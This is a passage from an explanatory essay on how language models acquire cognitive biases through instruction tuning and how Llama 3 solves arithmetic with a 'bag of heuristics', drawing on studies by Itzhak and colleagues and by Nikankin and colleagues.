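Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the models showed almost none before tuning. For the first two biases, most versions of OLMo ended up with scores below zero and most versions of T5 with scores above it, whichever instruction data they received. The original training seems to determine the direction of a bias, and the instruction data seems to bring it out. Itzhak and colleagues call this a "latent bias" in the original model, but they assume it in their causal framework and did not observe it inside the network.

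These results don't identify a limit as the cause. The researchers neither varied nor measured capacity, and the two models in their first comparison also differ in size. In their second comparison, they analysed versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two instruction datasets, and the biases of these versions also grouped by original model. Both original models have about 7 billion weights, so a difference in size can't explain why their biases differ. The remaining possible explanations are the training text, the details of the architecture and the course of training.

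Randomness in training also affects a model's biases. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and some starting values. Some biases were close to zero in one run and much higher in another. Across biases, the average of the three runs correlated with the original developers' tuned model at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of the mismatch comes from the researchers' tuning method, which uses less computation. But a bias that depends on the seed can't be the single best solution under the network's limits, because the limits were the same in every run.

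### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Except for the activations of gpt-oss-20b, the evidence on language models so far is about their answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the procedure that produces the answers. They studied how the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and two older models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =".

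To find the important components, the researchers ran a model on one problem and replaced one component's activation with its activation from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifted toward that of the second problem, they counted the component as important. The components they identified in the smaller Llama accounted for 96 percent of its performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

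Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely as the answer. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. Several of these rules together can give the answer, though no single rule does. In an invented example, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. A rule that the result is even leaves 16 of them, and a rule that it has a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 leaves 158, 168 and 178. One more rule about the range leaves only 158.

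Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Each unit ignores part of the information, but the network as a whole uses both numbers and usually gets the right answer. It is therefore quite unlike the single-cue rule and closer to a large collection of crude rules, one per unit, whose results are combined.

To check that the rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off the units for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the older models, switching off 25 units per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

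Resource limits might explain why the model uses a bag of rules. A table of every addition with a sum of up to 1,000 would need about half a million entries. The method taught in school is short, but it works digit by digit over several steps, whereas the model must answer at once and reads each of these numbers as a single token. The bag of rules takes less storage than the table and fewer steps than the school method. Nikankin and colleagues neither varied nor measured a limit, so this explanation remains a conjecture. They note that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

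Some of their results make a shortage of storage a less likely explanation. On average, the problems the model got wrong activated more rules than the ones it got right, but the rules pushed less strongly toward the right answer. If the model failed because it had too few rules, the problems it got wrong should have activated fewer. The mechanism also appeared in both versions of Llama 3, although one has almost nine times as many weights as the other.

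The course of training offers another explanation. Nikankin and colleagues found that the final rules in Pythia-6.9B appeared early and accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced a different method. They suggest that the model may overfit to simple strategies it learned early. By contrast, the small transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues studied stopped using their simple strategy after enough training.

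Earlier studies cited by Nikankin and colleagues found that small transformers trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, learned an exact algorithm. Those networks have far fewer weights than Llama 3, so small size alone doesn't force a network to use a bag of rules. However, arithmetic makes up all of their training and only a small part of a language model's. Whether a better procedure is worth the resources it uses may depend on how often the task comes up, as in the earlier calculation with the single-cue rule. Researchers could test this by training networks of the same size on texts with different amounts of arithmetic and checking whether an exact method replaces the rules as the share of arithmetic grows.
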